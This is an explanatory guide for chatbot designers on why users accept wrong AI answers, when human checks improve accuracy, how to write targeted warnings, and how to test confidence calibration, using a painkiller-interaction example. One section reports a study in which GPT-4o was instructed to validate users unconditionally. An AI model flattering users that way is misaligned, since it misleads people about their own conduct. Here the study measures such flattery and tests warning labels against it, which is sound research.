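The people in the puzzle experiments arguably behaved sensibly, because ChatGPT is usually right about short arithmetic problems and they had no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with it. Nave accepts part of this argument, telling The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right "it makes sense to surrender to it". Whether deferring is sensible depends on the kind of question.

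The film experiments partly answer the objection. When advice is good, people may say "I don't know" less often because they know more. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled this out by using advice that was almost always wrong, and their participants still answered more questions.

But the participants didn't know that the advice was bad. With 10 cents to win or lose, the average return from answering is

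10 cents × (chance of being right) − 10 cents × (chance of being wrong)

which is positive whenever the chance of being right is above one half. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant that as a probability, answering was the sensible choice. Their mistake was to believe the chatbot, and it was expensive. By the study's averages, they would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without AI.

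Telling these users to be more careful in general may achieve little, because they are already acting reasonably given what they believe. They need to know when the chatbot is likely to be wrong.

The film experiments measure what people do with bad advice, but not how often current chatbots give it. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three got the question about the car in an Italian comedy wrong but often got the others right. The experiments also don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with a chatbot that is usually right.

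The advice in the experiments was not always wrong. Two of the 18 stored answers, a white football kit and a green turtle, match answers that the researchers' key accepts. Someone who copied everything would therefore score about 11%, close to the 7–11% that people with AI scored when no money was at stake, so most of them probably copied nearly everything.

The stored answers also never included "I don't know". Some newer models decline to answer much more often, and their users might do the same, but these experiments didn't test that.

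### How far the results carry over to real users

Most of the participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The film studies paid a basic 30 pence, which rewards finishing quickly, and a wrong answer about a turtle does no harm. A person taking lisinopril has much more reason to be careful. But the participants who played for money knew what a mistake would cost them, while the user with the sore back may not know that the question involves their kidneys.

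The tasks also differ from ordinary use in how answers can be checked. Anyone can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers, yet most people who consulted the assistant missed its errors. The painkiller answer is harder to check because the user needs an outside source, such as a leaflet or a pharmacist. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether theirs looked anything up. Their figures therefore provide a baseline for how often people accept wrong answers, but not for how often they check answers against other sources.

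Each experiment also lasted a single session, whereas real users come back for months and may learn from mistakes or grow complacent. Two papers provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a decline in students' study time and learning in mathematics as cognitive surrender on a large scale, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines how users scrutinise answers in real conversations. But the mathematics study concerns what students learn, so it can't show how many wrong answers people accept.

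None of these experiments varied how the chatbot was marketed, and participants in the film studies never learned the model's name. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw describes AI as "an expert across all sorts of different domains" that is available at any time and rarely admits that a subject is outside its field. This is close to how companies advertise their chatbots. The link between trust and accepting errors is suggestive, but it doesn't show that such advertising would increase either.

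A designer should therefore treat 75–80% as a warning of how bad things could be, and measure the baseline again with the product's own users and questions. A small study could show one group the false painkiller answer, another a correct answer and a third no answer. Participants would choose what to do next from options that include "I don't know" and "I'd ask someone first", then say how sure they were. The designer should tell everyone the right answer before they leave.

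## Decide which answers need a human check

People who consult a chatbot accept most of its wrong answers. But making them check every answer would take a lot of their time and lead them to reject some right ones. A check is useful only if it leaves users right more often than if they accepted every answer.

### Deferring to an expert or weighing the advice

Philosophers disagree about the same choice when the expert is human. On one view, someone who reasonably judges that another person is more likely to get a question right should let that person's answer replace their own reasons. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, defends this view but limits it to questions on which the other person really is an authority. Someone who treats a pharmacist as an authority on medicines would stop weighing their own hunches about ibuprofen, but could still disagree with the pharmacist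 about politics.

The main argument for this view comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz and is about track records. Suppose the pharmacist makes fewer mistakes about medicines than her customer, who has no other information. He is as accurate as she is when he follows her advice, but only as accurate as he would be alone when he overrules her, so over many questions he would do better never to overrule her.

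Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert is an adviser whose word a person should weigh with everything else they know. In an example from Zagzebski, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski accepts that the patient may then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the advice as outrageous only by weighing it against what they already know. She also suggests that following an expert except when the advice is highly doubtful should work better than always obeying.

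Lackey's policy works better only if most of the advice people doubt is bad. Almost anyone would question a dose of 4,000 pills an hour, but "safe for everyone" sounds reasonable to most people, and some correct advice sounds odd.

A chatbot doesn't fit either role well. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so being a machine need not rule a chatbot out. But a thermometer does one job, and its owner can check its accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems could be authorities but few current ones qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy in a defined field and a way for users to notice errors. Narrow systems for reading medical images come closest. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further, arguing that AI systems lack the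 understanding that expertise requires, so only a person and a system working together could be an expert.

Lackey thinks an expert adviser must be able to answer questions and challenges, which a doctor who merely passes on a colleague's diagnosis can't do. A chatbot always has a reply, but it may abandon a right answer when a user objects. Lackey suggests that laypeople can judge advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen. These are poor tests of a chatbot, because it can give clear, patient answers that are wrong.

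Treating the chatbot as an adviser is still the safer default, because it doesn't require the chatbot to be reliable on every subject. But users who weigh its advice may not do better than users who just follow it. That depends on how often the answers they doubt are wrong, which a designer can measure.

### When a check improves the result

Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot's answer is right. Users accept right answers at rate *a* and wrong answers at rate *w*. When they reject an answer, they settle on their own, which is right with probability *q1* if the chatbot was right and *q2* if it was wrong.

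Users who accept everything are right with probability *p*. Users who judge each answer can end up right in three ways: by accepting a right answer, by rejecting a right answer but finding it again, or by rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one. Their accuracy is therefore

p × a + p × (1 − a) × q1 + (1 − p) × (1 − w) × q2

Subtracting *p* gives the gain or loss from checking. It is a gain only if

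(1 − p) × (1 − w) × q2 > p × (1 − a) × (1 − q1)

The left side is the share of answers that users correct, and the right side is the share they spoil by rejecting a right answer and ending up with a wrong one.

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 answers with *a* = 0.93, *w* = 0.80, *q1* = 0.5 and *q2* = 0.3. The acceptance rates are rounded from Shaw and Nave's laboratory study of puzzle-solving. The other inputs, including the two levels of chatbot accuracy, are illustrative.

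| | Chatbot right 95% of the time | Chatbot right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the chatbot | 950 | 600 |
| Right answers that users reject | about 67 | 42 |
| Right answers that users spoil | about 33 | 21 |
| Wrong answers from the chatbot | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong answers that users reject | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that users correct | 3 | 24 |
| **Right answers after checking** | **about 920 (92%)** | **603 (60.3%)** |

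With the better chatbot, checking lowers users' accuracy by three percentage points. They are almost three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but the chatbot gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so most of the answers they reject are right. With the weaker chatbot, checking raises accuracy slightly. With these inputs, checking improves accuracy only if the chatbot is right less than about 63% of the time.

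*q2* is set low because a user who doubts an answer about medicines can't work out the right one just by thinking harder. Shaw and Nave's puzzles could be solved that way, and people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one about 74% of the time. Using 74% for *q2* raises the break-even point to about 81%, still far below 95%.

A good source changes the result much more, because it also raises *q1*. Suppose the chatbot correctly advises against regular ibuprofen and the user doubts it. If the user guesses, they may well take the ibuprofen, but if they ask a pharmacist, they will probably hear the same advice. When *q1* is close to 1, users rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a check takes time but hardly reduces accuracy. The designer should therefore avoid raising doubts that users can only settle by guessing.

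The condition also treats all mistakes as equally bad. With the 95% chatbot, users spoil about 11 right answers for each wrong one they correct, so checking would make sense only if each correction prevented more than 11 times the harm that a spoiled answer causes. That could be true if the chatbot's errors threaten someone's kidneys and the spoiled answers only send people to the wrong aisle of a shop.

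### Checking a tenth of the answers

A designer can do better by directing users to the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the 95% chatbot again gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. The software flags 100 answers, which it could choose using a confidence signal, and 30 of those are wrong. Users check only the flagged answers and accept the rest. They correct 24 of the 30 errors and spoil 3 or 4 of the 70 right answers. Accuracy rises from 95% to about 97%, with a tenth of the work of checking every answer.

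These figures are also illustrative, and they depend on much better checking than the first calculation did. Here users correct 80% of the flagged errors, whereas in the table they corrected only 6% of all errors. If they treated flagged answers the same way as those in the table, they would correct about 2 of the 30 errors and change 2 or 3 right answers to wrong ones, so flagging would not reduce errors. The flag has to come with a source or other help that makes the answer easy to check well.

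Better checking doesn't remove the need for a flag. If users checked all 1,000 answers with the same skill, they would correct 40 errors but spoil about 48 right answers, leaving accuracy slightly below 95%. The flag helps because 30% of the answers it marks are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers.

The flag also misses 20 errors among the 900 unmarked answers. The calculation already assumes that users accept all 20, but an unmarked answer might look approved, so people who would otherwise have asked a pharmacist might not. A designer should count these missed errors as well as the ones users catch.

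### What happens when people work with a model

Experiments with people and AI systems often show the kind of loss in the first calculation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second gap was 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23).

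The same team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern in a larger collection of studies. People with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53 across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval includes the earlier figure, so the new estimate isn't evidence that the loss has grown.

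Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages, and the experiments covered many ways of working with AI besides checking its answers. So a designer can't use the averages to predict what will happen with a particular chatbot. But they do show why it matters what a company compares its product with. A company can truthfully report that people do better with its chatbot than without it, even if the chatbot's answers get worse when people check them.

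The calculations also assume that the chatbot is as accurate in conversations with users as it was in the company's tests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them to work through the same medical scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group worked without the models, mostly using search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

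Part of the loss occurred before the models answered. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, though in 7 of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models also misread some messages and sometimes gave very different answers to similar ones. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

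Participants then lost much of the useful information they received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

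Participants also had trouble choosing the right kind of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, which left people plenty of room to improve on them, but participants who used the models were right in fewer than 44.2%. Even when a model makes many errors, users can correct them only if they have some way to recognise them.

Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models will help users more. If these models ask for missing context more often, as OpenAI reports its own do, they could reduce the problems caused by incomplete messages, but that would not necessarily help people choose between several plausible suggestions.

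### How consistent current models are

A single test can make even a current model look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every related version.

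Some drop in the success rate is inevitable when every try must succeed. Even if each try had an independent 97% chance of success, four in a row would all succeed only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters because people use the chatbot repeatedly, and someone who has had three good answers may accept the fourth without checking it.

A designer can't use the result to estimate how often a chatbot will be wrong about medicines. Google's researchers chose starting questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A typed question about ibuprofen may get more consistent answers.

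A designer can still easily use this method to estimate how often the chatbot gets the painkiller question wrong. They can write the question in several ways, ask each version repeatedly and have a pharmacist mark the answers. Some versions should be as short and incomplete as real users' messages, which rarely list the user's age, medicines and kidney function.

### Sort questions by risk

Users already make rough decisions about when to rely on a model. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, these depend on how likely users think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Users can be mistaken about all three. For example, the user with the sore back may think nothing is at stake in taking a common painkiller. The designer therefore shouldn't leave users to decide which answers need a human check.

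The designer can sort the kinds of question people ask by how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, whether the user could undo that harm, and whether the user can check the answer.

To judge how likely an error is, the designer can start with Blanchard and colleagues' list of content that may be more error-prone or riskier (numbers, policy provisions, medical guidance and citations), and should replace it with test results as they become available. Lange's reasons for not deferring to an AI system also help: the question lies outside the field in which the system has been tested, the system has shown bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably didn't consider. The last reason applies to the painkiller question, because the user may have poor kidney function and not have mentioned it. An error is therefore more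 likely here than in the answer to a general question about what lisinopril does, even though the interaction is well documented.

An error can harm some users more than others. The combination does some people no harm but can cause acute kidney failure in others. Since the chatbot has no information about which kind of user is asking, the designer should sort the question by the harm a wrong answer could do to the more vulnerable users.

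The designer should treat harm that users are unlikely to notice as hard to reverse, because people can only undo a mistake they have noticed. The kidney damage from ibuprofen is usually reversible, and the user can stop taking the drug at any time. But nobody can feel a small rise in blood pressure, so the user may not know to stop.

The kind of help to offer depends on whether the user can check the answer. The user with the sore back can read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist, so it makes sense to prompt them to do so. If a user can't check the answer, asking them to be careful may only lead them to guess, so the chatbot should send them to someone who can judge the case.

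Here is how the painkiller question compares with some others:

| Question | Likelihood of error | Cost of error | Can the user undo it? | Can the user check it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the turtle in *Momo*? | High for some models | Almost none | Yes | Yes, by watching the film | No check needed |
| Which formula adds up this column? | Low | Usually small | Yes | Yes, by trying it on a few rows | No check needed for everyday use |
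| What does lisinopril do? | Low | Small | Yes | Yes, in the leaflet | No check needed |
| Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril? | Moderate, since it depends on the user's health | High for some users | Only if they notice | Yes, in the leaflet or with a pharmacist | Flag the answer and point to a source |
| Is my sudden, severe headache dangerous? | Moderate, since the user may leave out symptoms | Possibly fatal | No | No | Send the user to emergency care |

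The ratings are judgements, and the designer should revise them after testing. Likelihood of error isn't enough by itself to justify a check. A model may well get the turtle question wrong, but checking the answer would waste the user's time. The two questions about lisinopril show why a rule that flags every medical answer would be too broad.

A rough calculation can help with borderline cases. Suppose the chatbot gets 5% of questions like the painkiller one wrong, and a user who reads the leaflet catches 80% of those errors. One check in 25 then corrects an error. If each check takes three minutes, users spend 75 minutes reading for every error they correct. If one in ten of those errors would have harmed someone, users spend twelve and a half hours reading to prevent each case of harm. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing kidney failure, but not correcting the colour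 of a turtle.

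## Write warnings that the chatbot can be wrong

A designer who has worked out which answers need a check still has to let the user know, usually with a written warning. The line under ChatGPT's text box is a general one:

> ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.

A general warning that the chatbot can be wrong does little for a user who wants to take ibuprofen with lisinopril. The warning applied just as much to the spreadsheet formula the chatbot gave them last week, which worked, and it doesn't show that the chatbot's claim "safe for everyone" might be a mistake or where to check it.

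A better warning would appear directly above the answer:

> Answers about combining medicines can be wrong for some people, especially if they are older or have kidney problems. Before you take ibuprofen with lisinopril, read the section on other medicines in the lisinopril leaflet, or ask a pharmacist.

This targeted warning describes the kind of question that causes trouble, the people most at risk and a way to check the answer. The software can show it whenever it recognises a question about these two medicines, even if it can't detect an error in the answer. The designer can write the text in advance with a pharmacist's help, and it remains true even when the chatbot's answer is right.

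### Choose the wording, the place and the moment

A general warning takes almost no effort to write, doesn't go out of date and covers errors that nobody foresaw. Targeted warnings take more work, and the designer has to revise them whenever the model changes.

A warning shown once, for example at sign-up, has room for an explanation, but the user may not ask about, say, ibuprofen until months later. A permanent line or banner is on the screen when the user reads the answer, but it looks the same beside right and wrong answers. A warning inside the answer appears where the user is already reading, and it can change with the question. But it takes up space, and users will probably learn to skip it if every answer has one.

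The designer must also decide whether to put the warning before or after the answer. A user who reads it afterwards knows which claim it applies to, but may already have made up their mind. For the painkiller question it should come first, because many people will stop reading at "safe for everyone".

Microsoft's design guidance page *Hugging Chat* presents a general notice ("Generated content may be inaccurate or false") as an example of good practice. But it cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

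### What general warnings change

The most direct test of ChatGPT's own wording is *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). In it, 186 fourth-year medical students diagnosed three cases, each deliberately ambiguous between two diagnoses. After choosing one, they read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. Only some students saw the warning, which was displayed prominently with the feedback. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

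This is weaker evidence of failure than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds that a student changed their diagnosis or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only half as much weight as people did in earlier studies (0.15 against 0.30), which left little for a warning to reduce. Since both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial measured how often students took advice, not how well they spotted errors. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

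A German experiment from October 2023 tested a warning about a chatbot's sources. The 508 adult participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a chat on the subject. One group first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. Both groups gave similar ratings for the chatbot's trustworthiness and the credibility of its information. The warned group rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Participants' ratings were much more strongly linked to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the warning.

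The sunscreen chat was factually correct, so a large fall in its credibility would have been a bad result, and the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, showed American adults a misleading article that ChatGPT had written to make a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 people, one group saw ChatGPT's standard warning after the article. Another group read a 174-word passage before the article on why AI-generated text can be biased or false. Participants then rated how much they agreed with claims like those in the article.

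The standard warning had no significant effect on trust in AI or on the article's influence. The longer passage lowered trust in AI, but people who read the passage agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who had not. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers had become more suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws.

Their second experiment, with 620 people, supports this explanation. This time the article contained invented experts and statistics. Some readers then saw a 77-word correction, which summarised the main criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence. A passage about AI's limits, shown before the article, did not reduce it significantly, but the difference between the two measures was not significant either. The views of people who saw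 both did not differ significantly from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

A designer can't add a correction like this to the painkiller answer, because software that can detect the error should fix the answer instead. But the designer can include the facts a sceptical user would need, such as the risk to people with kidney problems.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A control group saw no label. For the others, one of three banners stayed above the chat throughout:

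- The first stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The third added that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. People who saw the second or third trusted the chatbot less, found it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they were about as convinced as the control group that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

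The contrast between opinions and influence is less sharp than the title implies. The statistically significant changes in opinion were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The labels that described the flattery also lowered people's conviction that they were right, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These effects were not significant, but they were not much smaller than the changes in opinion. Willingness to make amends hardly changed. The safest conclusion is that the labels changed opinions a little and behaviour less, if at all.

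### Reminders inside a tutor's answers

A classroom study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, had a more encouraging result. It involved 199 students on a Canadian university's databases course in spring 2024. The students answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, hidden instructions made the tutor end each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

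The tutor often gave poor advice on this question, so students' marks fell on average after they used it. The average drop, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.14 without the reminders and 0.05 with them. Bo and colleagues conclude that the reminders improved performance, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the result is better treated as suggestive. Students who saw reminders also changed slightly fewer of their answers, though this could easily be chance. They wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words against 22), a difference that is probably not due to chance. This may mean that they questioned the tutor more carefully, but asking the tutor again doesn't provide an independent check.

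If the effect is real, the placement of the reminders may be one reason. They came at the end of the reply the student was reading, while the sunscreen warning came before the chat and the flattery labels appeared above it. The wording may also have helped. The tutor wrote a new reminder each time, and some mentioned the student's own problem, so they were harder to skip than a fixed line.

The task also differed, in that the students were earning bonus marks on a question with a definite answer and had lecture material to compare with the tutor's advice. Answering alone first can't be the whole explanation, because the medical students did that too and their warning made no measurable difference.

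The study also can't show whether reminders would make students reject good advice, which is a real possibility. Blanchard and colleagues summarise a later comparison of three interventions, one of them a standing disclaimer. The interventions reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

### Why targeted warnings may do better

General warnings leave users to work out which answers are wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested notes on the kinds of item an AI often got wrong. They recruited 225 people online for one of three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's suggestions, and a third saw the suggestions plus these notes, such as "the model is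 20% accurate for this type of instance".

The researchers set the suggestions themselves. The suggestions were right for 19 of the 20 ordinary items each person saw. The notes covered two other groups of five items, and the suggestions were right for only two items in one group and one in the other.

People who had the AI with the notes were significantly more accurate than people without AI in two of the three tasks. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without the notes, though each group had only about 25 people. Blanchard and colleagues say the notes improved reliance across all three tasks, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

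The notes helped most with two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only its suggestions did worse on these birds than people with no AI. A note removed this disadvantage, apparently because people could tell the birds apart once they knew to look. In the review task, the notes made no significant difference on the items they covered. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong.

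The warning should name the leaflet and the pharmacist because the user with the sore back is in the same position as the people judging reviews. The flattery labels also described a specific fault, but they covered the whole conversation and gave users no way to check a particular reply.

Cabrera and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people with notes tended to rely more on the AI for items without a note. This helped in the experiment because the AI's suggestions for those items were nearly always right. With a chatbot, it could do harm if the designer has missed an important weakness.

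The notes changed how people used the AI but had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted it, so a designer who only asked users about trust would have missed the change.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such notes be actionable, simple and limited to faults that are common or have serious consequences. The painkiller warning meets the last condition because the possible kidney damage is serious, even if few users are at risk.

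### Find the weak points in the error logs

To write targeted warnings, a designer needs a large sample of the chatbot's answers that experts have marked as right or wrong. User complaints are not enough, because they include only the errors users noticed.

The designer can then group the answers by kind of question and look for groups with many errors. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing among them:

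coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

If a group of answers has high coverage, a single warning applies to many of the chatbot's errors, and if it has a high error ratio, the warning seldom appears beside a right answer. Broad groups tend to have high coverage but a low error ratio, as the table shows for an invented log of 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong. Each group in the table is part of the one above it.

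| Kind of question | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any medical question | 120 | 1,880 | 24% | 0.06 |
| Taking two medicines together | 40 | 360 | 8% | 0.11 |
| Taking two medicines together, when the user hasn't mentioned age or illnesses | 32 | 128 | 6.4% | 0.25 |

If every medical answer carried a warning, it would appear on about 16 right answers for each wrong one. If only the narrowest group of answers carried it, it would appear on four right answers for each wrong one, and still appear on 32 of the 40 wrong answers about combining medicines. The painkiller question belongs to this group.

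The right threshold for the error ratio depends on the possible consequences of an error. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5 in their tests, which means at least one wrong answer in three, but they note that a lower threshold may be justified in medicine.

The weak points also change from model to model. In a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem passed the threshold for a weak point with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only one did with the newer GPT-4o. Software that automatically searches for weak points and describes them had mixed success, so a person should check its descriptions against the log.

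Stringham and colleagues also taught users about a model's weak points, and the users became better at predicting when it would fail. In earlier research, similar teaching had not made people working with a language model more accurate. Both results can be true, because someone who knows that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one.

### The disappearance of medical warnings

Medicine is an obvious subject for targeted warnings, but even general medical disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 1,500 medical images and 500 questions that patients commonly search for. They ran every test three times, all in early 2025, and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or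 could not replace one.

| Year of the models' release | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions, the category that includes the painkiller question. The 2022 model added one to 0.3% of these answers, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

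Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% doesn't fit their other results. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, added disclaimers to 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%.

The researchers tested the models through the developer interface, so they did not count notices in the apps, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box. They also did not count advice to see a doctor. The newest models they tested are now more than a year and a half old, so a designer should repeat the count on the current product.

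O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study. Pataranutaporn suggests that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers to win more trust: "It's increasing the usage."

That is an outsider's view of the companies' motives. Models that diagnosed images more accurately also tended to add fewer disclaimers, so developers may also have decided that better models needed them less. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, because the companies don't publish how they build these safety features.

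The loss of statements that a chatbot is not a doctor may matter less than it seems from the figures, because general warnings like these have had little effect in experiments. Advice to see a doctor, which was not counted, may be more useful because it gives the patient something to do.

### How warnings fail

Many users do not take in the warning. In the German sunscreen experiment, 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had read anything about the chatbot's data sources. Excluding these participants did not change the results, so noticing a warning is not enough.

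Users may also notice a warning but think it applies to other people, a possibility that Ibrahim and colleagues raise about their labels. The better painkiller warning has this weakness too. Someone who doesn't know their kidneys work poorly could read it and conclude that the painkiller is safe for them, which is another reason to mention the pharmacist.

People who see the same message constantly begin to ignore it, which is called alert fatigue. Bo and colleagues accept that their reminders may wear off, and they tested the reminders on only one assignment. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Adapting the disclaimer is a good idea, but putting one on every answer risks causing alert fatigue.

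Marketing can also undo a warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that users who hear that a chatbot is reliable may assume somebody has already checked its answers. A warning can even increase trust in the chatbot, as it did for some respondents in a small survey of 52 people in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), who took disclaimers as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits.

Finally, a company can use a warning to pass the blame to the user. Pataranutaporn argues that when companies leave users to judge the answers, they free themselves of the obligation to give correct advice. Some students in the databases course objected to that arrangement. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes in an exam or assignment would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

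A warning is fair to users only if they can act on it, whatever its legal effect for the company. If the company knows that its chatbot often gives wrong answers about combining medicines, it should say so in the warning and keep working to improve those answers.

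## Show how sure the chatbot is of each answer

A targeted warning covers a kind of question, so the same text appears above right and wrong answers. A confidence signal estimates how likely each answer is to be right. If a user asked about ibuprofen and lisinopril, a signal that worked well would show a low figure beside "safe for everyone" and a high one beside "avoid regular ibuprofen". A signal that worked badly would show a high figure beside the false answer, making it look more trustworthy than it would with no signal.

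### Compare the confidence figures with the results

Before showing users any figure, the designer should test its calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The log of expert-marked answers behind the targeted warnings will do, as long as it also records the model's confidence. The designer groups the answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right, as in this invented log of 400 answers:

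| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |

If the chatbot were well calibrated, about 80 of the 100 answers in the middle row would be right. Only 65 are, so the chatbot is overconfident by 15 points. The calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

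calibration error = (200 × 5 + 100 × 15 + 100 × 5) ÷ 400 = 7.5 points

The designer can correct much of this error by showing the measured share of correct answers instead of the model's own rating. If the model rates its answers at 80% but only 65% of them are correct, the user sees 65%. The correction holds only for the model and the kind of question in the log.

A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence signal useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that gives every answer the same confidence has no calibration error if that figure equals its overall accuracy. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time could print "95%" under every answer, including "safe for everyone", and users wouldn't know which answers to check.

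The signal also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

### Where the estimate comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the designer can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. Free text is harder, because "Yes, it's safe" and "You can take them together" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Each wording can have a low probability even when the model almost always gives an answer with that meaning. The designer can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read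 off the probability of "true". But companies often don't give outside developers access to these probabilities.

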